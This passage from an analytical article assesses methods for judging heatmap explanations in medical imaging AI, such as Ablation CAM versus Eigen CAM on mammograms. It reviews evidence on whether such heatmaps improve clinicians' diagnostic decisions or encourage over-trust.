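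The mammography study compared two relatives of Grad-CAM, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM. Ablation CAM switches off feature maps one at a time and weights each by how much the model's score falls. Eigen CAM finds the main pattern in the feature maps (their first principal component) and highlights the areas where that pattern is strong. It is calculated without the model's output, so it can highlight a strong pattern that the later layers don't use.

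| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Change the radiation dose or rotate the image, then compare the maps | Similarity varied notably while the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Compare the map's brightest region with the lesion | Ablation CAM significantly better |
| Fidelity | Randomise layers or remove the brightest region, then compare maps and accuracy | Ablation CAM better |
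| Usefulness | None | Not measured |

The researchers plotted the scores and discussed only their direction in the text. They assessed consistency and fidelity with three measures of similarity between maps: structural similarity, mean squared error and intersection over union.

The consistency test is only partly realistic. Changing the dose is sensible, and synthetic images make it possible without exposing patients to extra radiation. But although the researchers describe the variations as subtle, their example of rotation is 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move during a mammogram. A map that changes after such a large rotation could still be stable in practice.

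For plausibility, the article's examples show one square centred on the brightest part of the map and another on the lesion. If the score is the intersection over union of these squares, it depends only on where the map peaks. Two equal squares would score 0.33 if they were offset by half their width and 0.6 if they were offset by a quarter. A compact spot and a haze over half the breast would get the same score if they peaked at the same point. This avoids penalising broad maps, which the chest X-ray radiologists may have preferred, but it ignores most of what a reader sees.

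### Does Ablation CAM really have higher fidelity?

The best evidence for Ablation CAM comes from a single-step deletion test. The detector's accuracy fell when the researchers removed the part of the mammogram that Ablation CAM highlighted most brightly, but not when they did the same with Eigen CAM. This suggests that the detector relied more on the regions in Ablation CAM's maps.

The other fidelity results are harder to interpret. Randomising the network's layers lowers its accuracy whichever heatmap method the researchers test, so that drop provides no information about the maps. The researchers similarly warn that accuracy alone would make both methods look faithful. Comparing the maps before and after randomisation is more informative, but the choice of layers matters, because Eigen CAM's map can't change if the tester randomises only layers that come after the feature maps used to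 produce it.

One of the article's examples of high fidelity could equally be an example of low fidelity. After the researchers removed the brightest region, the heatmap changed a lot but the prediction stayed the same. They take the change in the heatmap as a sign of fidelity, but in an ordinary deletion test the unchanged prediction would be a sign of low fidelity. The detector may have found other evidence and the heatmap correctly moved to it, or the first heatmap may have highlighted the wrong place.

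Ablation CAM did better on both plausibility and fidelity, but the two tests were likely to agree here. A map whose brightest region covers the lesion scores well on plausibility. Removing that region also removes the lesion, so the detector misses it and the map scores well on fidelity too. The scores should differ when a model relies on a shortcut. The researchers describe a classifier that does this by identifying sick patients from patient information in the image background, but they didn't test one. Training a second detector on synthetic mammograms with a marker that reveals which images contain lesions would have shown whether the framework can distinguish a faithful map from a plausible one.

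### Why the order of the tests matters

The researchers recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and involving clinicians only if a method passes all three. This saves clinicians' time, but it can discard the wrong maps.

Suppose a developer applies the tests to the classifier that uses background information. A faithful map highlights the background and fails on plausibility, so the developer never tests its fidelity. A less faithful method that happens to highlight the tumour moves on to the fidelity test. It should fail there, but the breast MRI study showed that some fidelity tests hardly distinguish a heatmap from chance. The developer could end up with a misleading explanation or none at all, and not learn that the classifier uses a shortcut.

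The researchers also say that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. Running both tests on every method would do this with little extra work, since neither test needs new readers. A low plausibility score with a high fidelity score would then be a reason to investigate the model.

### What a buyer could learn from the scorecard

The framework includes a two-part scorecard to accompany a product. The first part names the attribution method and software version, the intended users, the task and the model. It also lists known failures and describes how the developer validated the explanations. The second part gives the scores for the four criteria.

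The descriptive part may be more valuable to a hospital. A card for the detector in the case study would show that it was trained only on fatty breasts, so a hospital that screens many women with dense breasts would know to ask for separate results for them. A regulator could use the card to check whether a company that advertises "explainable" software has tested the explanations with clinicians. Without a usefulness score, good scores on the other three criteria don't support a claim that the heatmaps help doctors.

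The scores are difficult to use without a point of comparison. The framework has no pass marks, and the researchers say developers must justify thresholds separately for each application. A buyer would also need to see how a random map or a fixed template scores on the same images.

A good consistency score can hide a fault. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues found that altering images could lower a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps. Experts were less than 44.8% correct at recognising the altered images. The prototype would have done very well on a consistency test based only on the maps. A scorecard should therefore report how much both the model's output and the map changed.

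### Do heatmaps improve clinicians' decisions?

Usefulness is the criterion that matters most to a clinician, and the researchers say that only studies with medical professionals can measure it.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 evaluations from a search that ended in November 2025. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a benefit. However, that count includes explanations other than heatmaps, and some studies compared using an explained model with using no AI. For example, the review cites the neurosurgeons' improvement in grading gliomas as a positive result, although nearly all of it came from the model's prediction. It also reports that 31% of the decision changes those surgeons made because of the explanation were for the worse.

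The studies that bear most directly on mammography and breast cancer are mixed:

- In 2025, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. Accuracy was lower with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI. The clinicians also found them harder to understand, and their trust did not change significantly.
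- In 2023, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 mammography decisions from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect AI suggestions, with or without added numerical information.
- Also in 2023, Jungmann and colleagues reported that explanations improved the classification of suspicious breast findings, but only four radiologists took part.

Researchers designed the explanations by hand in the 2023 study with 92 radiologists, so it tested the effect of showing a heatmap, not the quality of an attribution method. A faithful map might do better if it looked wrong whenever the model was wrong, but the glioma heatmaps gave little warning of errors.

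Results from hospitals also conflict. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2020 deployment in which 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps alongside an AI's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses. In a 2025 study at three centres, grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound improved when real-time explanations were shown, though much of the improvement may have come from the AI's grades.

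The largest improvement comes from a weak experiment. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors per radiologist to about one), and their reading time fell by about 25%. But the radiologists had already seen every image once before they saw the heatmaps, which could explain much of the gain in both speed and accuracy. Having some of them start with the heatmaps would have helped separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of seeing the images twice.

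The benefit may also depend on the reader's experience. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI assistance raised junior residents' accuracy from 75.8% to 78.9% and senior residents' from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants' accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.9%, which was not statistically significant. The study compared reading with and without AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a heatmap, but it suggests that a usefulness score from residents may not apply to consultants.

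### How a useful heatmap can hide over-trust

An average improvement in accuracy can hide that readers are catching fewer of the model's errors. In an invented example, a model is right on 90 of 100 mammograms.

| Reader's correct answers | AI without heatmap | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right (90 scans) | 81 | 85 |
| When the model is wrong (10 scans) | 5 | 3 |
| All 100 scans | 86 | 88 |

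The heatmap makes the reader more accurate overall because it increases agreement with a model that is usually right. But with the heatmap, the reader corrects only three of the model's ten errors instead of five. If the model gets worse after a hospital installs a new scanner, the heatmap could lower the reader's accuracy. A scorecard should therefore report usefulness separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

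In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence found that explanations increased it, but only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer users of AI. Two of the six found a benefit. One showed readers similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis; neither relied on an ordinary heatmap. In another of the six, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, including, according to the review, in cases where the AI's output was deliberately wrong. That study had no comparison group that saw no explanation, so it can't show how much of the compliance was due to the explanations.

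### How often clinicians take part

Reviews disagree widely about how often researchers involve clinicians in validating explanations. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) states that only 10 of 124 studies, or 8%, used human-centred validation, but later gives ten as the number with any formal evaluation using defined metrics. Its table of those ten labels only two as user studies or user evaluations, and most of the others used measures such as deletion curves or overlap. On that count, the human-centred share would be 2 of 124, or less than 2%.

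The 8% figure is also a poor estimate for medical imaging in general. Fayaz and colleagues used "medical image segmentation" as a search term and restricted the subject area to computer science, so they could have missed work in clinical journals.

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a May 2026 review of 371 studies by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, found much more involvement by experts or users, who validated the explanations in 104 studies (28%). Another 74 used mixed methods, which would raise the share to 48% if all of them included experts. Only ten relied on quantitative metrics alone. The reviews' results may differ partly because they define validation differently, since it is much easier to have a radiologist glance at a few heatmaps than to run a reader study.

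Even when clinicians take part, researchers often ask only for their opinions. Of the 51 evaluations that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, eight were visual checks by one to three specialists and 13 were surveys. None of these 21 measured whether the explanations changed a diagnosis. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* also reports that researchers in dentistry rarely evaluate outcomes for clinicians.

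The samples are also usually small, with a median of ten participants per evaluation. In the largest evaluation, which had 118 participants, people preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps from LIME and LRP. Counterfactual images show how a scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. These participants were not medical experts, although the review appears to count them among its 861 clinicians.
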